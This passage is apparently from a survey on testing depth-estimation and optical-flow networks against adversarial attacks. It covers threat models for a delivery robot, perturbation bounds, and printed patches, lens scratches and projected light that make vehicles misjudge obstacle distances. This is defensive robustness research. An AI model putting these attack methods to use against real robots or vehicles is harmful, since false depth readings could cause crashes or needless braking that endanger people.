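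Whether a test should require plausible changes depends on the attacker. Someone who changes the physical scene can't avoid the plausibility constraints, so a test without them overstates the threat. Someone who writes to the depth file can ignore any constraint the system doesn't check, so including those constraints in the test would make the model look safer than it is.

### Bounds from norms, sensor noise and geometry

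A plain norm bound is easy to state and enforce, and it lets readers compare results across papers that use the same data scaling. But on a depth map, it doesn't account for how the sensor's accuracy changes with distance. A uniform budget of 0.31 m is about eight times the Kinect's random error at 5 m, which Khoshelham and Oude Elberink put at 4 cm. At half a metre, where the error is a few millimetres, the same budget is roughly a hundred times the error.

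A bound based on sensor noise fixes this by growing with distance. For a depth sensor that works by triangulation, such as a stereo camera or the Kinect, a small disparity error Δd causes a depth error of about

ΔZ ≈ Z² · Δd/(bf)

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the error. A bound based on this noise is approximately a constant budget in disparity, as in the last row of the table above. For this reason, Xie and colleagues use a depth bound that varies with distance. They also rebalance the depth and colour gradients, because grasping models are more sensitive to depth.

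A noise-based bound is easy to interpret because it limits the attacker to changes no larger than the sensor's own errors. A model that fails within this bound may still withstand ordinary noise, since random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. The tester also has to measure how far the readings are from the true distance, not just how much they vary. When Rossi and colleagues placed their panel 4 m straight ahead at sunset, the camera in high-accuracy mode measured an average distance of 3.66 m, although readings across the panel varied by only about 0.04 m. A bound based on this variation alone would be about one-ninth of the actual error.

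A geometric bound limits an object's size and shape rather than the values in a map. Tu and colleagues optimised the shape and colours of an object on a car's roof. They kept every point within 0.8 m of the centre horizontally and 0.5 m vertically, and added a penalty for rough surfaces. They rendered the object into both the lidar data and the camera image, including what it hides from view. They did this even when optimising against only one sensor, so depth and colour always agreed. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites a 2024 study that used one such object against camera, lidar and radar together.

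This is the most realistic of the three bounds for an attacker who can place things in the scene, but a limit on object size does not cover other attacks, such as the lights in *DoubleStar*. The renderer that Tu and colleagues used also ignores shadows, transparency and reflective materials. An attack that uses a realistic shape may still assume that the attacker knows more about the model than is realistic. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) criticises many attacks on fusion models, which combine several modalities, for assuming unrealistic white-box access. Its own method designs objects using only the confidence scores that the detectors return.

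These bounds suit different attackers, so a tester can use more than one. A noise-based bound suits an attacker who edits the depth data, and a geometric bound suits one who changes the scene. A plain norm bound is still useful for comparison with other papers if the tester also gives it in metres or pixels.

### A threat model for one robot

An example is a small delivery robot that drives outdoors with a RealSense D455 camera. The camera has two imagers for stereo depth, an infrared projector and a colour sensor, and its working range is about 0.4 to 6 m, according to *Deep Learning-Based 3D Reconstruction for Defect Detection in Shipbuilding Sub-Assemblies*. A fusion model uses the colour image and the depth map to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead.

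*SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 71 papers on attacks that feed false data to the sensors of robots and vehicles. Such work normally assumes that the attacker can't access the robot or install software on it, and can only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensor data. Such an attacker is a realistic concern for the delivery robot. Without access to the hardware, the camera images or the depth algorithm, Zhou and colleagues created false obstacles for a RealSense D415 and a commercial drone from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day.

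Xu and colleagues leave out attacks on software and networks. The delivery robot sends its depth maps to a remote computer that runs the model, so its threat model should also cover someone who can alter data on that connection. It could read as follows:

- The attacker wants the model to miss an obstacle within 2 m, or to report one where the path is clear. The tester reports the two results separately, with errors in metres.
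- The attacker knows the model's weights. In a second set of runs, the attacker sees only the distances that the model outputs.
- An attacker outside the robot can place one object, at most 0.5 m on each side, near the path. The tester renders it into both the colour image and the depth map. This attacker can also shine light at the camera, which the tester examines with the real camera because the renderer can't reproduce it.
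- An attacker on the connection can change colour values by up to 8/255, and each depth value by up to the camera's measured error at that distance. The tester repeats the attack with two and four times that error.
- On the connection, missing pixels stay missing, and changed depths stay within 0.4 to 6 m and on the levels that the camera can store. In a separate run, the attacker can also delete up to 30% of the depth values.
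- The statement excludes malicious software on the robot, changes to the model's weights and replacement of the whole data stream. An attacker who can replace both colour and depth could send a recording of an empty path, and a more robust model would not help.

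## Testing models that estimate depth

After defining what the attacker may change in a threat model, the tester needs a loss to optimise and a measure of the resulting error.

### From a class loss to a depth loss

Zhang and colleagues kept the attack formula from classification and replaced the class loss with a depth loss L, the L2 distance between the predicted and true depth maps.

This untargeted attack accepts any error anywhere in the image. It can ruin the estimates for buildings beside the road and leave the car ahead at the right distance. The targeted version uses an object mask M, which is 1 at the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and a chosen depth C. For a depth network f, an image x and its true depth map y, the attacker solves this problem:

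minimise L(f(x + δ), C·M + y ⊙ (1 − M)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The expression C·M + y ⊙ (1 − M) is the attacker's target depth map, with depth C on the object and the true depth everywhere else. If four pixels have true depths of (8, 8, 30, 50) metres and the first two show a car, then M = (1, 1, 0, 0) and C = 100 give the target (100, 100, 30, 50). Since the attacker now wants a small loss, each step moves the pixels against the sign of the gradient.

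*Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* uses a similar loss but divides each error by the target depth, so an error of 1 m counts ten times as much at 5 m as at 50 m. The researchers also tried adding a second term, taken from attacks on segmentation networks, that pushes the output away from the original prediction. The term helps in segmentation because class probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. Depth has no such limit, so if the original estimate is 10 m and the target is 11 m, the term still rewards a move to 12 m or 13 m, and the attack overshoots. In their tests, the attack came closer to the target without the second term.

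### Measuring the damage

The usual error measures for depth are absolute relative error and root-mean-square error (RMSE). Over N pixels with predicted depth d̂ and true depth d, they are

absolute relative error = (1/N) Σ |d̂ − d| / d

RMSE = √((1/N) Σ (d̂ − d)²)

An error of 2 m at 40 m and an error of 0.5 m at 10 m both give an absolute relative error of 5%. RMSE is in metres, and because it squares each error, a few large errors can raise it a lot.

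Absolute relative error and RMSE are averaged over all pixels, so they can barely change when a small object vanishes from the depth map. For example, in an image of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 20 m away covers two pixels in front of a wall at 40 m. Without an attack, the network overestimates every distance by 5%, placing the wall at 42 m and the pedestrian at 21 m. The absolute relative error is 0.050 and the RMSE is 2.0 m. An attack then moves the pedestrian to 42 m, level with the wall, which raises the absolute relative error to 0.052 and the RMSE to 2.2 m. Although the pedestrian has disappeared from the depth map, these increases are as small as the differences often reported between two ordinary networks.

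Zhang and colleagues therefore report a second number for targeted attacks, the average predicted depth over the object's own pixels. In the example, this average doubles from 21 m to 42 m. A tester should also keep the sign of the error, because making a car seem too far away may cause a crash, while making it seem too close causes needless braking.

Rescaling predictions can also hide the effect of an attack. Many single-image networks recover depth only up to an unknown factor, so testers commonly rescale each prediction to fit the true depths before they compute the error. If an attack makes the whole scene appear 30% closer, rescaling cancels the change and the attack seems to have had no effect. For one such network, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* avoids this problem by computing the factor on the clean image and reusing it for the attacked one.

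### Early attacks on single-image networks

Zhang and colleagues attacked four networks on KITTI in 2020, with a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255, twice the 8/255 that many later tests use. The networks differed only in their encoder, the part that extracts features from the image. The targets were cars, pedestrians and riders less than 50 m away, and C was 100 m. These are the results for I-FGSM with 20 steps and full access to the network:

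| Encoder | RMSE, clean | RMSE, untargeted attack | Mean object distance, clean | Mean object distance, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.2 m | 35 m | 21 m | 72 m |
| VGG-16 | 4.4 m | 37 m | 21 m | 75 m |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 m | 42 m | 21 m | 79 m |
| ResNet-101 | 4.7 m | 25 m | 21 m | 56 m |

A version of the attack with momentum pushed the ResNet-50 average to 80 m. In one image, Zhang and colleagues changed a car's estimated depth from 11.4 m to as little as 4.4 m or as much as 80.8 m, while a nearby pole kept its shape in the depth map.

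The choice of attack greatly affected the results. Single-step FGSM, with the same budget and access, moved the average object only to between 24 and 31 m. A tester who used only this attack would have concluded that objects hardly move. Perturbations made on one network and tried on another did little better, reaching an average of 36 m at most. A universal perturbation was weaker than an untargeted attack on each image. The momentum version brought the RMSE to a little over 7 m, or to between 8.6 and 9.8 m when the researchers optimised it against a segmentation network at the same time.

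Zhang and colleagues note that ResNet-50 was both the most accurate network and the most fragile, and they link this to an earlier claim that accurate models are easier to attack. Their evidence for this is weak because they compared only four networks, whose errors on unattacked images differ by half a metre.

*Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* tested how far an attacker can control a network's depth map. The researchers mainly attacked Monodepth2, which learns from stereo pairs or video but estimates depth from a single photograph. They used 200 KITTI scenes and limited the change to each pixel value to between 0.002 and 0.02 on a scale of 0–1, or about half a brightness level to five levels. They measured absolute relative error against the attacker's target depth map, so a low number means a successful attack. When they tried to make the whole scene appear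 10% closer or farther, the error was less than 0.5% at the largest limit and about 3% at the smallest. They could also make the network output the depth map of a different street, with cars missing or walls added.

Some targets were much harder to reach. Attacks meant to turn the depth map upside down left an error of about 15% even with the largest budget. To find out why, the researchers gave the network upside-down photographs with no attack. It still assigned small distances to the lower half of the image, which now showed sky. Driving photographs nearly always have the road at the bottom, so the network had learned to associate that position with short distances. An indoor network had no such bias, and a vertical flip was easier there than a horizontal one. Attacks meant to shift the depth of a single category by 10% missed by about 1% for vehicles and vegetation, but by about 6% for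 people and traffic signs.

To remove an object, the researchers filled its outline in the target map with depths interpolated from the edge. Perturbing the whole image could remove cyclists and pedestrians completely. When they perturbed only the object's pixels, some objects disappeared and others left fragments. When they perturbed everything except the object, parts of it still disappeared. A test that perturbs only the object's pixels can therefore make the network look safer than it is.

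The researchers concluded that "we are safe for now", because the perturbations did not transfer between networks and took about 12 seconds per frame to compute. But a perturbation optimised on two networks together worked on both. Their conclusion also applies only to attacks that need a new perturbation for each image, and *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* removed that need the same year.

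The study optimises its patches to make the network estimate a fixed depth, either 3 m or 150 m, regardless of the scene behind them. The loss is the difference between that depth and the network's estimate, summed over the patch's pixels only. During optimisation, the patch's size, angle and brightness were varied at random so that it would not depend on one position or one photograph. In digital tests on KITTI images, one of two networks gave depths close to the target inside the patch. The estimates of the other network, which had a more complex design, changed much less. The attack creates a false surface at the patch, while the rest of the depth map stays mostly correct. The study presents its results as example images without averages, so it shows that such patches exist but not how often they work.

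### Depth estimation on top of DINOv2

Recent depth models often start from a general-purpose vision model such as Meta's DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large set of unlabelled images. Developers add a small output layer, or head, that turns the model's features into depth estimates. Such broad training might plausibly make these estimates more robust than those of the 2020 networks.

The available tests give little support for this. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked two sizes of DINOv2 with depth heads on the indoor scenes of NYU-v2, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. DepthPGD, a version of PGD with a loss on every depth pixel, raised the RMSE of the smaller model from 0.49 to 2.60 m and that of the larger one from 0.46 to 2.74 m. In rooms where most surfaces are a few metres away, errors of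 that size leave little usable depth. The errors grew by a factor of about five to six, compared with five to ten for the KITTI networks in the table above. But the two results can't be used to rank the models, because Zhang and colleagues allowed twice the perturbation and depth errors can be far larger on a street than in a room.

The other attack in the study does not use the depth head. In a transformer, attention weights set how much each part of the image contributes to the features of every other part. Silva and colleagues perturbed the photograph so that the last layer's attention weights overlapped as little as possible with those for the clean photograph. The RMSE rose to 1.50 m for the smaller model and 1.35 m for the larger. That is roughly half the error that DepthPGD caused, but the attacker needs only the DINOv2 weights, which anyone can download. Keeping a depth head secret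 therefore gives only partial protection if it is built on a public model. Attacking the model's final features instead gave an RMSE of 1.44 m for the smaller model and 1.07 m for the larger. Silva and colleagues suggest that attention matters more for depth because the task depends on spatial relations between pixels.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* tests a defence with a similar set-up. It uses 648 NYU-v2 images, a linear head on DINOv2, and PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The loss is the absolute difference between predicted and true depth. Four steps can reach the edge of the budget, which leaves six for searching along it. The protocol is convenient to copy, but ten steps is low compared with the 250 that Silva and colleagues ran for their own attack and the 500 used in the Monodepth2 attacks.

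Neither DINOv2 test covers Depth Anything, a widely used family of depth models that also builds on DINOv2. Its decoder is larger than a linear head and was trained on far more depth data, so the numbers above don't apply to it. The attack on attention is more worrying because it needs nothing specific to the head. A tester would have to rerun both attacks on Depth Anything and account for scale, since its standard versions output relative depth.

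### Why stereo is different

An attack on a single-image network changes the cues the network uses to infer distance, while one on a stereo network has to hide the correct match between the two views or create a false one.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* treats four steps of stereo matching as separate targets. The network extracts features, scores the candidate disparities, smooths the scores using neighbouring pixels, and turns them into one disparity. The last step is usually an average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities, which an attacker can exploit. With KITTI's cameras, a disparity of 40 pixels means a depth of 9.7 m and one of 10 pixels means 39 m. If an attack makes the two equally likely, the average is 25 pixels, and the network reports a surface at 15.6 m where nothing exists.

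The standard measure of failure in stereo is D1-all, the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. D1-all doesn't measure how large the resulting depth errors are. A disparity error just over 3 pixels changes the estimated depth of a point at 10 m by less than a metre, but can make a point at 50 m appear to be at 36 m or 81 m.

### DispBench

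Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *DISPBENCH*, built a tool that runs the same attacks on different stereo networks. It offers FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, and CosPGD, which is meant for outputs with a value at every pixel. Ordinary PGD averages the loss over the image, so pixels that are already badly wrong can dominate the gradient. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by the similarity between its prediction and the truth:

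Σᵢ cos(predictionᵢ, truthᵢ) · Lᵢ

The attack converts the predicted and correct depths at each pixel into distributions, then weights the pixel's loss by their cosine similarity. The loss at a pixel with a similarity of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of the loss at a pixel with 0.1, so the attack concentrates on pixels the model still gets right.

DispBench's adversarial results cover KITTI 2015 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. They appear in one appendix chart, from which Agnihotri and colleagues draw no conclusions. Their stated findings concern noise, blur and weather effects. Only two of the tool's four networks had published weights for KITTI 2015, an older convolutional network called GWCNet and a newer transformer called STTR. The attacks are untargeted and digital, and their equations contain no condition linking changes in the left image to those in the right.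 DispBench is therefore more useful at present as software than as evidence about which stereo designs resist attack. A tester can run it on a new network under fixed settings, but should report disparity errors for each object as well as the image average.

### Stereo patches without pixel optimisation

A printed patch has to look the same to both cameras in a stereo pair, which severely limits the attacker. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* first tests patches optimised pixel by pixel against nine stereo networks, with a separate loss for each of the four matching steps. Each patch covered about 9% of a KITTI image and appeared at consistent positions in the two views. Most of these patches worked when the attacker had full access to the network.

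The attacks almost never worked on another network. Across the 72 pairs of different source and target networks that the nine networks give, D1-all stayed below 0.1 in 85% of pairs for attacks on the features, and in all pairs for attacks on the smoothing step or the final disparity. Optimising against three networks together did not help, and neither did two other methods that improve transfer elsewhere.

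The researchers' second attack, PatchHunter, builds a patch from nine visual attributes, such as shape, colour, texture and blur, instead of individual pixels. These attributes allow about 44,000 combinations. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tries combinations and uses the resulting D1-all as its reward, so it needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. On KITTI images outside the search set, the best pattern for each network produced a D1-all between 0.62 and 0.90.

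These scores count only pixels inside the patch. If the rest of the depth map stayed correct, a score of 0.90 would be about 0.08 over the whole image. Counting only the patch makes sense for a patch attack, but the scores can't be compared with ordinary D1-all scores in benchmark tables.

The patterns also transferred between networks: no pair stayed below 0.1, and 60% of pairs exceeded 0.5. Most of the successful patterns combined repeated blocks, many small gaps and sharp edges. Repetition gives the network several equally good matches. If a pattern repeats every 12 pixels and the true disparity is 39, then 27 and 51 fit just as well but put the surface at 14.4 m or 7.6 m instead of 10 m. The gaps interfere with smoothing, which assumes that neighbouring pixels lie at similar depths. Three classical stereo algorithms, which have no trained weights, also produced badly distorted disparities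 on one of the patches. This suggests the weakness lies in matching itself more than in any one network. Railings and fences have some of the same features, so photographs of them would be a simple first test.

Retraining made the networks more robust, but testing them only on the old patterns would have exaggerated the improvement. The researchers fine-tuned three of the networks on patches with these features, and D1-all for the old patterns fell from over 0.7 to about 0.05 or less. A new search against the retrained networks then found patterns that raised D1-all to between 0.29 and 0.34.

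### Attacks with light

Light can break the rule that both cameras see the same pattern, as the false obstacles in *DoubleStar* show. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* argues that this attack needs equipment running at the scene and works reliably only in low light. The objection about lighting is fair, though *DoubleStar* also reports false obstacles by day, at about half the night-time range.

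Kusakabe and colleagues avoid the gap between simulation and reality by optimising their projector attack on single-image depth estimation in the real world. They project each candidate light pattern onto the real object, photograph the result and score the network's output, which they call physics-in-the-loop optimisation. A search algorithm that needs no gradients then proposes the next candidates. Testing on the real object accounts for the projector's colours, the camera and stray light, so any pattern that succeeds during the search has already worked physically. However, the result is specific to that projector, object and room, so a tester would have to repeat the search to learn how a model behaves elsewhere.

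### Scratched lenses

The attack in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* works without anyone present once the lens or its protective cover has been scratched. The researchers first simulated scratches in 892 frames from nuScenes, a driving dataset with lidar distances. For each short sequence showing one vehicle, they used only the depth network's outputs to search for a single scratch pattern that would shift the vehicle's estimated depth in a chosen direction.

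The study's main figures are changes in signed relative error, which is the predicted distance minus the true one, divided by the true one. The largest were −32 percentage points for the network md4all and +36 for DCPI-Depth, both at night. Each change is relative to the network's error without the scratch, so it differs from the total error. Without the scratch, md4all already placed vehicles 14% too far away at night. With it, md4all placed them about 19% too close, so a car at 20 m would move from 22.8 m to 16.3 m. The change for Monodepth2 was slightly smaller, at −29 points, but that network already underestimated distances by 11%. With the scratch, it underestimated them by 40% and would place the same car at 12 m.

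Random scratches changed the average error by at most 8 points. Ordinary wear is therefore unlikely to do as much harm as a deliberate scratch, though 8 points is not negligible.

An attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which vehicles the camera will record, so the researchers optimised scratches on some scenes and tested them on others with vehicles at similar distances and angles. The scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the network, the time of day and the direction. Networks that detect vehicles and place them in three dimensions were harder to mislead than those that estimate a full depth map, with changes of at most 8.5 points. The researchers think that information about typical vehicle sizes protects them.

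A second camera did not protect the depth estimate either. The researchers scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean, which produced a streak in only one image. The true match was therefore missing, and the system selected a false one. Where the streak appeared, the system reported a continuous surface about 2 m away, although the real surface was 21 m away. A vehicle using this depth map would brake for a nonexistent obstacle.

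None of the three countermeasures they tried stopped the attack:

- Software that removes lens flare reduced the shift, but it risks deleting real parts of the scene.
- General image enhancement left some of the effect in place and sometimes made it larger.
- Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, failed once the researchers optimised a new scratch against the retrained network.

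They recommend inspecting the lens and its cover instead. They did not test systems that combine cameras with lidar or radar, where the second sensor's reading could conflict with the false distance. They also did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where the distance between the glass and the lens would change the streak.

### How far digital results carried over

Each small perturbation in the first KITTI studies is made for a single photograph and covers all of it, so an attacker would have to edit the image file rather than alter the physical scene. These studies measure how sensitive a network is, but they give little evidence of what an attacker who can only stand beside the road could do.

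Digital tests predicted which network a printed patch would fool more accurately than they predicted the size of the error. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, the network that failed in digital tests also failed with a printed patch, even when the patch was turned by 15 degrees. The other network was again more resistant. A patch meant to look 150 m away had almost no effect on this second network near the bottom of the image, but near the top the estimated depth came closer to 150 m. This fits the Monodepth2 result, in which position in the image was a cue to distance.

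The PatchHunter study compared three settings. Its patterns scored between 0.62 and 0.90 on KITTI and between 0.41 and 0.76 in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers then drove a small vehicle with stereo cameras towards two printed patches, one built from PatchHunter's preferred features and one optimised pixel by pixel on a different network. These are the D1-all scores by distance:

| Distance to patch | Pattern-based patch | Pixel-optimised patch |
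|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 4–6 m | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 6–8 m | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 8–10 m | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The pattern-based patch clearly still worked after printing, but mostly at close range. Its average score fell from 0.7 in ordinary daylight to about 0.4 in deep shade or direct noon sun. The scores come from single stereo pairs. A vehicle that combines its depth estimates over time would have had several mostly correct ones before it came within 6 m, and the study doesn't show whether the false depth would then override them.

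A simulator seems good enough for choosing which patches to print, though its scores poorly predict the distance at which the patches will work. In the PatchHunter study, patterns that transferred well on KITTI largely did so in CARLA too. Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that simulators such as CARLA can't stand in for the real world, because they found no correlation between how well stereo networks performed under noise and weather effects on synthetic images and on KITTI. But only two of their networks had weights for both datasets, which is too few for such a general conclusion.

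The scratches in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* also worked outside the dataset used to design them. The researchers optimised them on nuScenes, with no data from the test site. There, two cameras filmed a car driving towards them, one through a scratched cover and one through a clean cover. The effect was strongest with the car about 20 m away, where md4all's daytime estimate moved to about 26 m, and weak nearer than 15 m and beyond 30 m. With the car's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%, which confirms that the light triggers the attack. Even with clean covers on both cameras, the estimated distances differed slightly at night. For md4all the difference was 3.3% towards the camera, the same direction as the scratches' effect at night, so a small part of that effect may come from the cameras themselves.

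Neither of these road tests had lidar to measure the true distance. The scratch study used the clean camera's estimate as the reference. In the PatchHunter study, the researchers coloured over the patches in the recorded images and used the network's output for the coloured area as the reference. Both methods measure how much an attack changes the estimate, but not any error that was already there. At night on nuScenes, md4all overestimated distances by 14%, so an attack that pulled a car 14% closer would have counted as a success even though it made the estimate more accurate. A tester who repeats either experiment should add a lidar, or at least mark measured distances on the road.

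## Testing models that estimate optical flow

An optical flow network, like a stereo network, matches two images, but the match can lie in any direction. A tester therefore can't just check whether the estimate is too large or too small. The tester has to choose which wrong motion to aim for, how to score the result and what to compare it with, and these choices can determine whether the network looks robust.

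### The first patch attack

Ranjan and colleagues wanted one patch that would work anywhere in any street scene. They pasted the same circular patch at the same place in both frames and varied its position, angle and size at random during optimisation. The network's own flow on the clean frames served as the reference. Their loss is the cosine of the angle between the clean vector f and the attacked vector f̌, averaged over pixels:

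cos θ = (f · f̌) / (‖f‖ ‖f̌‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The attacker minimises it, which pushes the network towards reversing the direction of all the motion it estimates.

The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. If the clean vector is (4, 3), an attacked vector of (8, 6) has a cosine of 1 although it is 5 pixels off. The vectors (−4, −3) and (−0.04, −0.03) both have a cosine of −1, but they are 10 and about 5 pixels off. The attack therefore doesn't directly maximise the endpoint error (EPE), which the researchers report.

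They tested five networks on the 200 annotated KITTI 2015 pairs, placing the patch at a random position in each pair. FlowNetC (the FlowNet version with a correlation layer) and FlowNet2 (a stack of several FlowNets) are encoder-decoder networks, which shrink the images to a small grid of features and then expand it into a flow field. SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future use a spatial pyramid, estimating rough motion at low resolution and refining it at higher resolutions. The table gives the EPE in pixels for three patch sizes, each expressed as a share of the image.

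| Network | No patch | 0.1% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

In FlowNetC, most of the damage lay outside the patch. One patch covering about 0.5% of the image disturbed the estimated flow in about half of the image.

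Ranjan and colleagues also optimised a patch against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and moved it between frames as if it were fixed to a stationary object. It raised FlowNetC's EPE to 86 pixels, although they hadn't optimised it against FlowNetC itself. FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC, which makes this weaker evidence of transfer. PWC-Net's error didn't rise, even though they had optimised the patch against it. Two classical methods, EpicFlow and LDOF, also barely changed.

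### Encoder-decoder design or correlation layer

Ranjan and colleagues concluded that the encoder-decoder design made the networks vulnerable. To examine the networks' internal behavior, they pasted the patch onto an image of random noise and gave the network that image twice, so the true flow was zero everywhere. In this zero-flow test, FlowNetC's encoder spread the patch's influence across the whole image, and the layers that enlarge the features then amplified it. PWC-Net wrongly estimated large motions at low resolution, with or without the patch, but corrected these errors at higher resolutions.

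An encoder-decoder design alone can't explain the failure. Schrodi and colleagues pointed to FlowNetS, an encoder-decoder network like FlowNetC but without a correlation layer. With a patch covering 2.1% of each image, placed where it did the most harm, FlowNetS's EPE rose only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels, while FlowNetC's rose from 11.5 to 52.7.

They then traced the failure by replacing features inside the network. First they ran FlowNetC on frames with a patch of random noise and saved its internal features. Then they put the adversarial patch in the same place, ran the network again and replaced the features at one point in the network with the saved ones. Without any replacement, the adversarial patch produced an EPE of 26.0 pixels. Replacing the output of the correlation layer reduced this to 12.7, while replacing the output of a branch that bypasses that layer gave 28.4. The harmful signal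 therefore reaches the rest of the network through the correlation scores.

The optimised patches contained repeated patterns, which Schrodi and colleagues suspected were disrupting the matching. As in the stereo patches, repetition creates several equally good matches, and the correlation layer scores them all highly. Later layers spread these ambiguous scores into the surroundings, where they outweigh the correct ones. Classical flow methods face the same difficulty, known as the aperture problem, because you can't tell how far a repeated pattern has moved when you see it through a small window.

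Other networks with correlation layers cope better with adversarial patches than FlowNetC because their features draw on larger areas of the image. Each feature that enters FlowNetC's correlation layer draws on a 31 × 31 pixel square. In the middle of a patch 102 pixels wide, that square contains only the patch. The corresponding square is 106 pixels wide in RAFT, which refines its flow estimate in repeated steps, and 631 pixels wide in PWC-Net. Their features can therefore include parts of the scene around the patch, which helps to identify the correct match.

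### Stripes instead of an optimised patch

If repetition causes the failure, an attacker shouldn't need optimisation. Schrodi and colleagues tested this with a round patch of fine black and white stripes, which they drew by hand. They moved it across a grid of positions in every image and recorded the median and the worst EPE. These are their results for patches 102 pixels wide, next to the worst EPE for optimised patches of the same size:

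| Network | No patch | Optimised patch, worst place | Stripes, median place | Stripes, worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.5 | 52.7 | 23.4 | 46.1 |
| FlowNetS | 14.3 | 17.4 | 14.6 | 20.1 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 21.6 |
| PWC-Net | 12.6 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 16.9 |
| RAFT | 5.9 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 8.7 |

On FlowNetC, the stripes did nearly as much damage as the optimised patch. Thicker stripes did less damage, as the explanation predicts, because fewer repetitions fit into the window.

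RAFT's median error fell slightly when the researchers added the striped patch, because of the scoring. The patch stays at the same place in both frames, so they set the true flow beneath it to zero. RAFT correctly estimates zero motion there, and these easy pixels replace harder ones. A tester can avoid this effect by scoring the area outside the patch separately.

Schrodi and colleagues also modified FlowNetC to make it more robust. They added layers before the correlation layer, which widened the window from 31 to 103 pixels, and trained the network with RAFT's procedure. The resulting network, Robust FlowNetC, had an EPE of 10.0 pixels without a patch and 13.1 with stripes placed where they raised the error most. Patches optimised against the new network raised the EPE to about 12.5, no more than the stripes did.

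Since they changed the training as well as the design, this result alone doesn't show that the window matters. Two further tests support the explanation. Among several versions of FlowNetC, wider windows generally went with smaller errors under attack. The researchers also deliberately weakened RAFT by giving it FlowNetC's narrow encoder and removing its separate context branch. With stripes in the worst place, the error rose from 8.7 to 19.1 pixels, although the altered network was almost as accurate as the original on clean frames. Either change alone raised the error only to between 10 and 11 pixels.

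This evidence favours the explanation from Schrodi and colleagues. A correlation layer is vulnerable when its features cover too little of the scene, and a decoder can then spread the error. The two accounts also lead to different advice. Ranjan and colleagues recommended building image pyramids and correlations into networks, but FlowNetC already had a correlation layer, which is where its failure began.

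### Conflicting results for FlowNet2

With a 2.1% patch, Ranjan and colleagues measured an EPE of 38.6 pixels for FlowNet2, but Schrodi and colleagues measured only 12.4. Schrodi and colleagues' figure should have been higher, because they searched for the worst patch position while Ranjan and colleagues placed the patch at random.

Much of the gap comes from preprocessing. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 were trained on images with values scaled to 0–1 and the average colour then subtracted. Schrodi and colleagues found that the 2019 study had scaled the images to between −1 and 1 instead. When they repeated their own attack with that scaling, FlowNet2's error under attack rose from 12.4 to 27.6 pixels and FlowNetC's from 52.7 to 94.5. The wrong scaling exaggerated the weakness of both networks, but FlowNetC's remained severe with the correct scaling.

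Scaling can't explain the whole difference. With the 2019 study's scaling, even the worst position gave 27.6 pixels, less than the 38.6 that Ranjan and colleagues found at random positions. Their patch was probably stronger, or some other detail of the set-up differed.

The optimised patch in the later study was also weak. It raised FlowNet2's error to 12.4 pixels, while the hand-drawn stripes raised it to 21.6. An optimiser that could choose any pattern, including stripes, should have done at least as well. The stripes are therefore an easy way to check any patch attack against a flow network. If they raise the error more than the optimised patch does, the optimisation has failed.

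Schmalfuss and colleagues applied the patch that Ranjan and colleagues had made for FlowNet2 and found that it moved the network's output by only 0.99 pixels on average. For the EPE to rise from 11.9 to 38.6, the output would have to move by at least 26.7 pixels on average. Schmalfuss and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. A patch made for wrongly scaled images may lose its effect when the scaling is correct, which would fit the explanation by Schrodi and colleagues.

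Before attacking a network, a tester should reproduce its published error on clean frames. This check could have revealed the scaling error in Ranjan and colleagues' test of FlowNetC, where they measured a clean endpoint error (EPE) of 14.6 pixels, compared with 11.5 under the correct scaling.

### Patches in real scenes

Ranjan and colleagues printed the patch they optimised against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net and filmed it in real scenes. It disrupted FlowNetC equally well with a moving and a stationary camera, but it disrupted FlowNet2 more when the camera moved. When a person stepped in front of the patch, the effect disappeared. They present these results as example frames and a video, without error measurements, so the test shows that a printed patch can work but doesn't establish how often it does.

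Yamanaka and colleagues (2021) optimised a single patch against two kinds of network at once, one that estimates depth from a single image and one that estimates flow, and it misled both. If a vehicle checks its depth estimate against its flow estimate, the two can therefore fail together. The 2026 infrared attack extends physical tests of flow networks beyond visible light. Some defences try to find and remove patches before the images reach the network, but these defences also need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past them.

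### PCFA, step by step

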